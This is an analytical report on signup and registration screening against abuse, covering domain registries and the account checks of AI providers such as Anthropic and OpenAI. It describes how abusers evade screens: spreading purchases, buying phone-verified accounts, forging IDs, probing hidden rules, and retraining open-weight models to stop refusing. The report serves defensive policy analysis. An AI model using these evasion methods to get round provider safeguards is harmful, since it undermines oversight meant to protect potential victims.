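*Premadoma* (2021), a later article on EURid's screening system, reports that malicious .eu registrations declined after EURid began using it. The article also describes changes in the "malicious registration ecosystem" since then and quantifies three possible evasion patterns. The decline is encouraging, but while some abusers may have given up, others may have moved to another domain ending or found a way past the screen.

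A few campaigns were already adapting before EURid deployed the system. Desmet shows that the campaign described earlier, which combined two email accounts with four street addresses, also used four registrars over its eight months. Changing registrars gives an attacker a cleaner record on one signal, but the reused email accounts still linked the campaign's domain names.

The campaign with 98 software-generated registrants was better hidden. Desmet's team ran a clustering algorithm on the blocklisted registrations, and the 30 largest of its 432 clusters contained 92% of all campaign registrations. But the algorithm split this campaign across 18 smaller clusters, probably because no single fake registrant registered many domains.

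Many abusers made much less effort. Desmet calls them lazy because they reuse fake identities, make typing errors and take weekends off. Between July 2017 and December 2018, while Premadoma was running, the most prominent actor still registered more than 25,000 names. But a list of prominent actors leaves out anyone who hid well.

### Spreading purchases over time

According to Nosyk and colleagues, Premadoma's designers argued that attackers can evade models based on bulk patterns by spreading registrations over several days with inactive periods in between. In the earlier example of PREDATOR's batch model, a registrar that averaged 4 names per five-minute window had less than a one-in-a-million chance of adding 40 in one window. Spreading the 40 names over 40 windows adds only one name to each. Counts at this registrar typically vary by about 3.5 names (the square root of the variance,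 12), so a window with 5 names instead of 4 is ordinary.

Premadoma is less sensitive to timing because it also compares contact details. But three of its four reputation scores for registrars, email providers and other facilitators cover only the past 15, 30 or 60 days. After a pause of more than two months, only the all-time score still includes the attacker's earlier domain names.

Attackers who register slowly can still be caught if they keep the same identity. Robberechts found that abusers of .be domains reuse contact details over a long period, so a list of details from old cases catches some of them. To avoid detection by both pace and contact details, an attacker has to slow down and keep inventing new identities.

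Slowing down is a disadvantage for attackers who need a lot of names. One of the 20 campaigns at .eu registered 1,978 blocklisted names in 37 days, or about 53 a day. Another registered 154 in 306 days, or about one every two days. At that rate, it would take almost 11 years to reach 1,978. The slow campaign may have had other reasons for its pace, but the comparison shows roughly how much time an attacker could lose. Slower attackers also lose any bulk discount, and a stolen credit card may stop working before they finish.

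Desmet (2019), in *Detecting and preventing DNS abuse in .eu*, found that three of the five largest campaigns of early 2018 registered names continuously and two registered them in bulk. One of the bulk buyers then put its names into use gradually. This could help against a blocklist that adds names only after they send spam, but not against a registration screen, because the whole purchase is visible on the first day. In this case it didn't work against the blocklists either, because they listed the names before the attackers used them.

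*PaDAWaNS* (Brands, 2019), a thesis on fake webshops written for SIDN's research lab, treats the extra work for attackers as the main benefit of screening. Taking shops down achieves little when criminals can replace 100 of them with 200 new ones within a week. If a registry can recognise how a group behaves, the group has to change many aspects of that behaviour after every registration.

Brands borrows the security researcher David Bianco's "pyramid of pain", which ranks clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. An internet address is at the bottom because it is easy to change, while the attacker's tools are higher up because they take more work to replace. On this view, a screen that relies on the hour of registration or the spelling of a street name won't work for long once attackers know about it. A screen that forces them to rebuild their software or find a new source of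 payment cards should work for longer.

The INFERMAL data suggest that attackers value automation. Registrars that let customers register domains or create accounts through an API had 401% more malicious domains, while those with strict registration restrictions had 63% fewer. These are statistical associations, so they don't prove that removing an API would cut abuse by that much. Still, making people complete each registration by hand seems likely to hinder bulk abusers most.

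### Attacks that need no suspicious registration

Phishers can break into an existing website instead of registering a domain. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that 66.1% of the phishing domains it studied had been registered for malicious purposes. A registration screen could not catch the remaining third. If a screen caught 70% of the malicious registrations, it would catch only about 46% of all the phishing domains (0.70 × 0.661).

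The VirusTotal study described earlier estimated that only 10.7% of malicious domains were compromised. It covers many kinds of abuse besides phishing and uses a different method to separate compromised domains from those registered by attackers, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The higher figure is probably the better guide for phishing.

Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues point out in *COMAR* that an attacker who breaks into a site also benefits from the good reputation its owner has built. Their system distinguishes compromised domains from maliciously registered ones with 97% accuracy, but its most useful features come from the website's content, which doesn't exist when the domain is registered.

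A wrong response can also punish the victim. Maroofi and colleagues cite research in which hosting companies responded to compromised websites by suspending or terminating the customer's account more than half the time. An AI provider faces a similar problem when somebody steals a customer's password or API key, because the customer signed up honestly and may not know about the misuse.

Old domains offer attackers some of the same advantages. A name that once hosted a genuine site keeps some of its reputation after the owner abandons it, which Brands calls residual trust. Security software is therefore less likely to block a fake shop that replaces the site. If the name has expired, the registry can see that someone is registering it again, so both PREDATOR and the Belgian classifier use re-registration as a signal. If the owner sells the name privately instead, there may be no new registration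 to screen.

Attackers can also register their own domains and wait before using them. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, scanners flagged 29.9% of attacker-created domains within a week of registration, but a tenth were more than 403 days old when flagged. Some of those older domains may have been in use for months before any scanner detected them, so the figures don't show how long attackers waited.

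Waiting helps attackers evade later checks more than it helps them pass a signup screen, which decides on the first day. But it does weaken the screen indirectly, because if a registry labels an attacker's unused name benign after 30 days, it trains its next model to accept similar names. An AI company could make the same mistake with accounts that behave normally for a few months.

### Free hosting under a trusted name

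Phishers who don't want to buy or hack a domain can open a free account with a web host. The host gives them an address under its own domain, so the registry never sees a new registration. Attackers have also used cloud storage and other shared services this way.

*Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026), the latest annual study by the consulting group Interisle, reports that phishing from free and cheap hosting accounts grew. It had fallen the year before, mostly because phishers used Google's Blogspot less. The growth came from other providers, and the five most abused hosts have changed a lot over the six years of studies.

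Attackers favor these accounts because companies trust the host's domain. Many security systems accept any address under pages.dev or windows.net, and sites there come with a valid security certificate. Strutt and Piscitello add that some hosts offer AI tools that can produce near copies of a brand's login page. Several of the services are for software developers, and the hosts find it hard to spot disguised malicious code quickly.

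A web host that wants to stop phishing has to judge new accounts, much as an AI company does. It has fewer clues at signup than a domain registry, because it doesn't get a revealing domain name and many of its customers pay nothing. As phishers move to free hosting, they avoid the registries, which have published systems for predicting abuse. Hosts can at least inspect the finished website.

### Buying accounts that have passed the checks

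Someone who can't or doesn't want to get through a signup check may be able to buy an account from a specialist. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) regularly bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months to track prices and learn how the merchants worked. The median price was about 4 cents, so Twitter's signup checks evidently added very little to the cost of an account.

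The researchers also used the purchased accounts as reliable examples of fraud to build a classifier. It found several million accounts from the same market, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Immediately afterwards, about 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery, but two weeks later the figure was 54%. Disabling the accounts had destroyed the merchants' stock, but they could soon supply working accounts again.

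Phone verification is supposed to make each account more expensive. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) tested how well this worked at Google. The researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified accounts over ten months and also examined 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Criminals had obtained many of the phone numbers from free internet phone services. Others were short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, which the researchers suspected came from businesses that complete verifications for a fee.

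Prices for verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% while cheap sources of phone numbers were available, until Google penalised numbers from the phone companies that criminals used most. A phone check therefore costs an attacker only as much as the cheapest number it accepts. Anthropic refuses internet-based numbers, which removes one cheap source but can't stop account sellers from using real mobile numbers.

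The market price of accounts is a useful test of a signup check because it includes everything a merchant has to pay to pass the check. If the price stays the same after a company adds a new check, the check probably isn't much of an obstacle. The published prices for Twitter and Google accounts are more than a decade old, so they are a poor guide to what an AI account costs now. An AI company could find out by buying accounts on its own service, as these researchers did.

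The next table shows why price matters more for bulk abuse. The figure of 24,000 accounts comes from Anthropic's distillation case, and every price except the 4 cents is invented.

| Price per account | One account | 24,000 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.04 | $0.04 | $960 |
| $1 | $1 | $24,000 |
| $20 | $20 | $480,000 |

An AI laboratory might think copying a competitor's model was worth even $480,000, but a spammer almost certainly wouldn't pay that much. A $20 cost wouldn't deter someone planning one serious crime.

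Ordinary criminals seem to respond to small differences in domain prices. Nosyk and colleagues found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains. Under the same model, adding a dollar to the fee would be associated with about a third fewer malicious domains, although some of those abusers would buy elsewhere.

### Forged identities

A fake name and address take almost no effort to produce with a tool like Laravel Faker, which generated the 98 invented registrants at .eu. Identity documents are supposed to be harder to fake, but image generators have made it easier. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including generated or altered identity documents that criminals used to get around customer checks.

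Remote identity checks are vulnerable to generated images because the customer usually supplies pictures of both the document and the face. If software can make both, a match between them proves little. The provider can look for signs that an image was generated, but a stricter check will usually reject more genuine people. The American study of five identity products tested only genuine people, so we can't tell from its results which product was best at stopping fakes. A product that rejects few honest customers may also accept more forgeries.

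A government-issued electronic identity, which EURid already accepts, is harder to forge than a photographed document because the provider can verify it cryptographically. But it doesn't help if merchants can find real people willing to pass the check and then sell the account.

Identity checks probably still deter some abusers, particularly those who need many accounts and would have to find a new person or make a new forgery for each. They are weaker evidence about any single customer, because an attacker needs only one good forgery to pass.

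### Should the detection methods stay secret?

SIDN and DNS Belgium have exchanged the source code of their screening systems but don't plan to publish it. According to SIDN Labs, they believe outsiders who understood the methods could devise and test ways around them. They prefer to work with other registries through CENTR, the association of European national registries.

It is reasonable to worry about revealing clues that attackers can easily change. If a registry treats orders placed at night as more suspicious, an attacker who knows this will order during the day. Secrecy is less important for clues that are hard to change. Maroofi and colleagues published all 38 features of their system, which they describe as hard to evade. The features used by PREDATOR and Premadoma are also public, although the exact weights and the lists of bad contact details aren't.

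Attackers can also learn about a secret system by testing it. When the .eu or .be registry holds a name, the buyer soon learns that something about the order looked suspicious. An attacker can submit many slightly different orders and compare which ones go through. An AI company that refuses customers immediately would reveal the same information. Delaying the response or checking the account quietly would reveal less, but would also leave honest customers wondering what was wrong.

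The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the system works or whom it treats unfairly. A mistaken rule could flag people from one country for years, and each customer would see only their own case. Sharing code with a few trusted outsiders reduces this problem. SIDN added several warning signs from the Belgian system to RegCheck, and van den Hout says this definitely improved its performance. But other registries share most of SIDN's interests, so they may notice missed criminals sooner than wrongly flagged customers.

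A provider could keep its rules private and still let independent researchers test them under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish error rates for different groups of customers, which would expose unfair treatment without giving attackers much help.

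## Does screening reduce abuse or move it elsewhere?

Stricter registration rules can clear spammers out of a domain ending within days, but in the best-documented case the spammers moved to another ending and sent as much spam as before. How much abuse a screen prevents overall therefore depends on what the people it turns away can use instead.

### How spammers left .cn

In 2007 and 2008, CNNIC, the registry for China's .cn, sold names for one yuan, or about 15 US cents. Buyers needed little documentation, so spammers used .cn for throwaway names. On 14 December 2009, CNNIC began to require paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of non-Chinese registrars. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

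*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) describes what the spammers did next. The researchers collected domains from three spam feeds between mid-November 2009 and mid-March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000.

New .cn registrations almost disappeared within days. The spammers had rarely bought names under Russia's .ru before, but they registered a burst of them in mid-December. From mid-January, they registered about as many .ru names as they previously had .cn names.

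Spammers went on advertising .cn sites for about six weeks, then switched to .ru within a week in late January. Liu and colleagues suggest that the switch took six weeks because spammers were using up a stock of cheap names. The total volume of spam didn't fall.

Much of the drop in .cn registrations came before CNNIC announced the change on 11 December. The researchers wonder whether some spammers had inside knowledge. Something else may have started the decline, but without the new rules it's hard to explain why spammers stayed away from .cn afterwards. The price and the paperwork changed together, so the case doesn't show which mattered more.

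The rules also didn't keep abuse under .cn low permanently. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) counts 55,627 phishing domains under .cn in the year to April 2024, the fourth-highest total of any top-level domain. Phishers had registered about half of them, and the rest belonged to hacked sites. The registry still required some identity verification, but a name cost only about $5.

### Why most pharmacy spammers didn't bother to move

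eNom, a registrar with over 8% of the world market, tried removing abusive names after registration. Critics had accused it of ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. In September 2010, it agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies, to find customers who were breaking the law.

Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com names that were advertised in spam and led to pharmacy sites. eNom had registered 1,223 of them. By late January 2011, it had suspended 825 (67%). Another 57 were no longer in .com, 190 were still active, and the owners had transferred 151 (12%) to other registrars. A hundred of the transferred names went to one registrar, Realtime, over three days in October. All 100 names belonged to the same pharmacy sales programme, which was probably trying to save them from suspension.

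These were losses for the spammers, who at .cn had kept the names they already owned. The researchers suspect that owners transferred only names they had invested in, for example by getting them to rank well in search engines. Buying replacements for the others was easier than transferring them.

The suspensions had a small effect on pharmacy spam as a whole. The 825 suspended names were about 6% of the list, and some would have dropped out of .com anyway, since 47% of the pharmacy names at other registrars did so before they expired.

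Liu and colleagues conclude that takedowns can work under several conditions. The registrar has to act before spammers recover the cost of the name. This is difficult when they use names only briefly. The operators of one large network of hacked computers used each name for less than six days on average. Enough registrars also have to take part that spammers can't easily switch to one that doesn't. Finally, somebody has to keep finding spammers' new names and have enough influence to get registrars to act. LegitScript did this for pharmacies, but its work had little effect on sites selling fake watches or counterfeit software.

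The researchers expect local measures to fail and want ICANN to impose stricter rules worldwide, such as a photo ID requirement. Their two cases are better evidence that local measures fail than that a global rule would work, because neither case tested a global rule. Nosyk and colleagues warn that attackers facing identity checks everywhere might steal identities or break into legitimate websites instead.

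### What followed the end of free Freenom names

Freenom gave away domain names under five country endings, including .tk and .ml. Meta sued the company for ignoring abuse complaints, and Freenom stopped accepting new registrations in early 2023. Netcraft blocked phishing on 2,865 domains under these endings in January and 462 in June, according to its *Impact of Freenom halting registrations on cybercrime*. Part of the drop occurred because Gabon took back its ending, .ga, and deactivated millions of existing names.

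Interisle compared phishing worldwide in the year to April 2023 with the year after. "New endings" here means generic domain endings that opened from 2014 onwards, such as .top and .shop.

| | May 2022 – Apr 2023 | May 2023 – Apr 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing attacks | 1,850,392 | 1,897,952 | +3% |
| Domains reported for phishing | 1,124,679 | 1,117,670 | –1% |
| Share of those domains under new endings | 25% | 42% | +17 points |
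| Attacks using free subdomains | 302,086 | 454,948 | +51% |

This looks similar to what happened with .cn, with phishers losing one source of free names and finding others. But some of the changes that followed the closure had other causes.

Phishing domains under the new endings rose from about 281,000 to 469,000, while the total barely changed and .com, .net and the older generic endings kept roughly the same share. Most of the increase must therefore match a decrease in country endings, the group that included Freenom's. This ties the rise fairly strongly to Freenom's closure, though Interisle attributes only part of it to the closure because some registries were also selling new names very cheaply.

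Phishers also switch domain endings without being forced to. Malicious registrations under .us peaked in January 2023 and then fell, although Interisle found no change in the registration process when it tested .us registrars in May 2024.

The evidence that phishers moved to free subdomain hosting is weaker. Attacks using it had already quadrupled between Interisle's 2021 and 2023 reports, or roughly doubled each year, so the later growth of 51% was a slowdown in percentage terms. The whole increase came from Google's services, while attacks at all other subdomain providers combined fell by about 8%. One campaign impersonating the Russian energy company Gazprom used at least 44,461 subdomains on Google's Blogger service. If phishers had turned to free hosting mainly because they lost Freenom, the increase would probably have been spread over more hosts.

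Freenom's closure may still have prevented some phishing. The 3% rise in attacks was the smallest since Interisle began measuring in 2020, though Interisle can't tell why. The number of phishing domains dropped in February 2023 and seems to have recovered only by January 2024. If the closure caused that drop, phishers took most of a year to replace Freenom, while the .cn spammers needed about a month.

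### Did .eu prevent abuse or export it?

The screen may have caused the fall in malicious .eu registrations that *Premadoma* reports. But the very big campaigns described earlier ended in March 2018, and malicious registrations would have fallen then with or without a screen. *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in .eu* (Desmet and Van Wesemael, 2019) also reports that about half of the malicious registrations came through a single registrar, so a change at that registrar could have made a large difference.

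Even if the screen caused the whole decline, some abusers may have gone elsewhere, and global figures are too coarse to show it. The .eu registry suspended 58,966 names in 2018. If as many malicious names had moved to generic endings in 2025, they would have added only about 0.7% to the 8.5 million names with those endings that Interisle found on blocklists.

According to another Interisle study, summarised by EURid (2025), malicious registrations worldwide rose by 149% in a year. The same study presents .eu as an example of effective prevention. These findings are compatible because one registry can protect its own domain ending while abuse grows almost everywhere else.

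### Why stricter registrars have less abuse

The INFERMAL study covers many more registrars than these cases do. Nosyk and colleagues matched 14,474 phishing domains to the prices and practices of 31 registrars across 165 domain endings, then fitted two statistical models.

The first model predicts how many malicious domains there are for each pairing of a registrar with an ending, such as GoDaddy and .com. It uses 14 features:

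log(expected malicious domains) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Each x is a feature and each b is its coefficient. The presence of a feature multiplies the expected count by e^b. For registration restrictions, such as proof of identity or a local address, b is –1.01. Since e^–1.01 is about 0.36, a pairing with restrictions has a little over a third as many malicious domains as a similar one without them.

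| Feature | Difference in malicious domains |
| --- | --- |
| Registration restrictions | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone validation before purchase | 70% fewer |
| API for registering domains or creating accounts | 401% more |
| Payment by bank transfer accepted | 74% fewer |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

The previous section's figure of 49% more malicious domains per dollar applies to promotional discounts. A dollar off the regular price is associated with only 6.6% more, so a dollar added to it would be associated with about 7% fewer, not a third fewer as suggested there.

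The result for certificates shows why these correlations shouldn't be read as effects. A free certificate makes a phishing site look more trustworthy, so giving certificates away is unlikely to deter four-fifths of phishers. The registrars that do so probably differ from the others in some way the model doesn't measure.

One such difference is the number of names a registrar sells under a domain ending, which none of the 14 features measures. An ending reserved for lawyers will have few phishing domains partly because it has few domains of any kind, and a registrar with an API may have more abuse partly because it has more customers.

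The second model addresses this by comparing the malicious domains with about 15,400 benign ones, which the researchers sampled to reflect registrars' market shares. It estimates the odds that a domain is malicious, with a separate baseline for each registrar and each domain ending. In this model, restrictions lower the odds by only 19%.

The gap between 63% and 19% suggests that places with restrictions also have fewer honest registrations. Taken at face value, the two results imply about 54% fewer, since 0.37 / 0.81 is about 0.46. This rough calculation combines two different models and doesn't show whether restrictions deter honest buyers or small specialised registries are more likely to have restrictions.

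In the second model, the measured features explain only 11% of the variation. Adding the baselines for registrars and domain endings raises this to 47%, so unmeasured factors account for much of what makes a registrar attractive to phishers.

Interisle found a similar pattern among country endings in the European Union. Those without registration requirements had 5.2 maliciously registered phishing domains per 10,000 names, compared with 1.5 for those that verify identity in some way. In Asia, the endings that verify identity had a slightly higher rate than those without requirements, but only when Interisle included .cn. Leaving out an outlier can be reasonable, but .cn is also the best-known example of a registry that tightened its rules.

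Neither INFERMAL nor this comparison measures displacement. They compare registrars or registries with each other, and a strict one will look better whether its abusers gave up or moved to another. Suppose two registrars each have 100 malicious domains, and one introduces a check that keeps out 63. That registrar will have 37 either way, but the two together will have 137 if the abusers give up and 200 if they all move to the other registrar.

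| | Strict registrar | Other registrar | Total | Strict registrar has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the check | 100 | 100 | 200 | The same number |
| All 63 abusers give up | 37 | 100 | 137 | 63% fewer |
| All 63 abusers move | 37 | 163 | 200 | 77% fewer |

A comparison between two registrars makes a check look most effective when all the abusers it turns away move to the other registrar, because they add to the abuse there. A registrar can reasonably use the INFERMAL results to decide how to reduce abuse among its own customers, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people would escape phishing.

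### When do abusers give up?

In *Domain Registration Policy Strategies and the Fight against Online Crime* (2018), Szurdi and Christin compare several possible registration policies. They expect strict identity checks and measures against bulk buying to have only a local effect if one registry adopts them, and a wider effect if most do.

In a game-theoretic model of this question, one group of registries cooperates against crime and the rest don't. Each group sets its prices and identity checks, and buyers then choose where to register. In the version with the strictest bulk pricing, the cost of each domain name rises steeply with the number a buyer holds under one identity, so criminals have to pay for either expensive names or more fake identities.

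Whether screening reduces abuse or moves it elsewhere depends heavily on how much value buyers lose by switching registries. If a name is worth the same to buyers everywhere, both honest and malicious buyers leave the strict registries. If a name at a strict registry is worth 100 times as much as one elsewhere, buyers who can't afford the higher prices there stop registering altogether. Real spammers are much closer to the first case, because almost any name works for them.

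Even buyers who stay may do nearly as much harm as before. When a fake identity costs $100 in the model, people who profit from misspelled versions of popular web addresses register 82% fewer names but lose only about 17% of their profit, because they give up their least valuable names. Operators of networks of hacked computers register 90% fewer names and lose 41% of their profit. A registry that judged screening by the drop in malicious names would greatly overestimate how much it had hurt these criminals.

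The most successful criminals in the model continue under every policy, and a real case also suggests that some would. *Combating Malicious Domain Registrations via Public Policy* (Szurdi and Christin, 2025) quotes a report on one actor who had spent over $1 million on more than 500,000 .bond names since 2022. The actor evidently found the names worth buying at about $2 each.

The quality of the substitute matters, as does the difficulty of getting it. A .ru name worked just as well for spammers as a .cn name. A hacked website can also replace a registered domain, but Szurdi and Christin point out that it takes more work to obtain. If abusers have to use a worse substitute, screening can reduce harm even when none of them stop.

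These two factors combine in a simple way. Let m be the share of refused abusers who move elsewhere, and q the harm each can do there as a fraction of what they would have done before:

share of harm prevented = 1 – m × q

At .cn, nearly all refused abusers moved elsewhere and remained about as effective, so the rules prevented almost no harm. If 60% of refused abusers moved and were half as effective afterwards, the screen would prevent 70% of the harm they would otherwise have done.

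Cooperation between providers lowers m by leaving abusers fewer places to go. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* found that ten registrars handled 59.2% of the attacker-created domains whose registrar was known. It suggests that stricter policies at those ten could substantially reduce the total. But another 4,464 registrars handled the rest, and many of them would presumably accept the attackers' business. Even if attackers do move, Szurdi and Christin argue that malicious names are easier to block once they are concentrated at a few uncooperative registries.

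### Where would a refused AI customer go?

Someone who can't open an account with one AI company can try another, buy access from a reseller or download an open-weight model.

A customer refused by one AI company can try another by filling in another form, so a single strict company would mostly send its abusers to competitors. However, only a few companies offer the most capable models, whereas thousands of registrars sell domains. If those few AI companies had similar checks, and perhaps shared some of their warning signs, a refused customer would soon run out of equally good alternatives.

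A reseller can supply the same model that the company refused to provide, so q is close to 1. The reseller still needs accounts, and a screen that catches bulk signups would make them more expensive. But it wouldn't affect accounts that resellers had already opened. Like the spammers with their leftover .cn names, resellers could keep using those accounts until they ran out or the company banned them.

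An open-weight model needs no account, so signup screening can't keep anyone from using it. Closed models' remaining advantage is that they are more capable, but their lead is short. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

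These gaps set a rough upper limit on how long a signup screen can delay someone who is willing to wait. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January and open-weight models match it six months later. A person refused an account in January waits until July, and one refused in May waits two months. A person refused after July doesn't wait at all. With a three-month gap, the screen stops delaying people in April.

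The real delay could be longer or shorter. Benchmarks average over many tasks, and open-weight models may lag further behind on the particular skill an attacker needs. The largest open-weight models also require expensive hardware. An attacker can rent access from a hosting company instead, but would need an account there, and that company could also screen its customers.

For some kinds of misuse, an open-weight model may even work better than a closed one. Closed models refuse many harmful requests, and their developers can monitor conversations and ban users. Someone running a model on their own computer can retrain it to stop refusing, without anyone monitoring what they do. Screening could therefore push suspicious customers away from a service whose staff might have noticed them and toward models that staff can't monitor. The spammers who moved from .cn to .ru were still visible, because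 blocklists covered .ru too.

The effect of a refusal therefore depends on what the customer wanted. A scammer who needs convincing emails can use an open-weight model instead, so refusing them protects the company but probably protects few victims. A laboratory trying to copy Claude needs Claude's own answers, which no open-weight model can replace, so it is likely to keep trying to get accounts, directly or through resellers.

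An attacker who wants the newest hacking abilities would face a delay of several months. The delay could help if software developers use it to find and fix the flaws the attacker would exploit. It helps less against threats that defenders can't do much to prepare for in half a year.

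## What do AI providers check at signup now?

Most people can open an account with Anthropic or OpenAI without showing an identity document. The companies ask for one mainly when an account looks suspicious or when the customer wants a stronger or less restricted model. Neither has said publicly whether it scores new accounts for likely misuse.

### Checks on new accounts

The main check on new Claude users is phone verification. The number must be from a place where Anthropic offers the service and able to receive texts, so landlines don't work. Anthropic lets people verify up to three accounts with one number and refuses it for a fourth.

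OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* gives the same limit of three accounts per phone number. OpenAI applies this limit when a customer creates their first API key, the secret code that lets a developer's software use the model. This can happen well after the customer opens the account.

At three accounts per phone number, someone who wanted 24,000 accounts, as in Anthropic's distillation case, would need at least 8,000 numbers. A person who wants one account can use their own phone.

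The check is also weak evidence of where a customer lives, because people can travel with a phone or buy a foreign number. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese article on the history of Claude bans, describes a user who kept an account for more than a year while knowing that Anthropic doesn't serve mainland China. Anthropic eventually closed the account, but the reason it gave was that its system indicated the user was under 18. If this one user's story is accurate, Anthropic estimates at least some things about its users that they haven't told it. By then, though, it had a year of the user's activity to analyze, which it wouldn't have at signup.

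### Identity checks on selected Claude accounts

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the checks. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital IDs or student cards.

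Persona stores the images, but Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and what it may do with them. Anthropic staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't store copies itself or use the images to train its models.

By late August 2026, Anthropic's instructions also covered businesses. Someone verifying an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and show their own photo ID.

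Anthropic added the checks to its privacy policy in an update published on 8 June 2026, which took effect on 8 July. ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of company policies, shows the new wording. The data collected can include the document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to match the face to the document. The changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans for consumers, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business customers have separate contracts. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service.

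The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Anthropic's privacy policy update concerned a "small subset" of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and verification gave them a way to appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports the same explanation.

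The help page gives a broader description, in which users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. A routine check could reach people who aren't suspected of anything. The two descriptions are compatible if such checks are rare, but Anthropic had not released a total by 12 November, according to EconoTimes.

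An identity check on a flagged account is a signup screen only if the flag came from signup data. If the flag came from the user's prompts, Anthropic is reacting to conduct and using the identity document to decide what to do next. The company hasn't said how many flags come from each source.

### Rules about countries and owners

Some checks enforce eligibility rules rather than identify people who will cause harm. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled by companies based in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, even if all its staff are in Singapore.

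Anthropic justified the rule on security grounds, arguing that governments could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies might copy its models. The rule therefore uses ownership as a crude predictor of misuse. It will exclude many firms with harmless plans, and it won't screen out a criminal in a country that Anthropic serves.

Anthropic's updated regions policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Russian-controlled organisations cover the Claude website, the API and access through cloud platforms. The rule dates from the previous year, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), although many Russian outlets presented it as new.

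A company's ownership is harder to check than a phone number. A registration number lets Anthropic look up a company, but many public registers don't show who ultimately controls it. The fields AWS lists for its Bedrock form don't include the company's owners. If anyone checks who owns a Bedrock customer, they probably do so after AWS has granted access.

Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a country Anthropic serves, who lost a paid account immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Anthropic's published rules concern location and ownership and don't list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension.

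EconoTimes reports that some Chinese users lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept using Claude. One user passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day the updated policy took effect. These differences are evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply ban certain passports. It may treat a passport as one of several signs that a person is in an unsupported country, but it hasn't confirmed this.

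An earlier version of the help page listed being under 18 and being in an unsupported location among the reasons Anthropic might ban someone after verification. The later version lists only repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms as examples, so a rejected user now learns less about the possible reasons.

### Checks for stronger capabilities

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to pass an ID check to use its latest models. The ID has to come from a country on OpenAI's list. When OpenAI introduced the check, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone who wanted 100 verified organisations at once would have needed IDs from 100 people.

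In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the technology consultancy Forrester suggests several reasons for the policy, including keeping out developers from certain countries, protecting the models from copying, and connecting a real person to harmful requests that get past the safeguards. These are Forrester's guesses, but a company could pursue all three aims without predicting which customers will misuse a model.

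OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which started in February 2026, gives approved users more help with cybersecurity work, such as finding flaws in software. Ordinary accounts might not get this help because attackers could use it too. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme's early participants included Bank of America, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike.

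OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** reduces refusals of cybersecurity requests on two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The company's Astra model keeps its standard safeguards.
- **Daybreak Red** needs separate approval. It reduces refusals on Astra and makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval, and the organisation can use it only from internet addresses on an approved list.

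Individuals applying to OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme need a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware key (a small physical device for signing in) before the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks and "trust signals such as device health". Persona runs the check, as it does for Anthropic. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region. Organisations go through a separate process.

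Biometric Update gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for existing individual members to get a hardware key. OpenAI's latest guidance gives 1 October.

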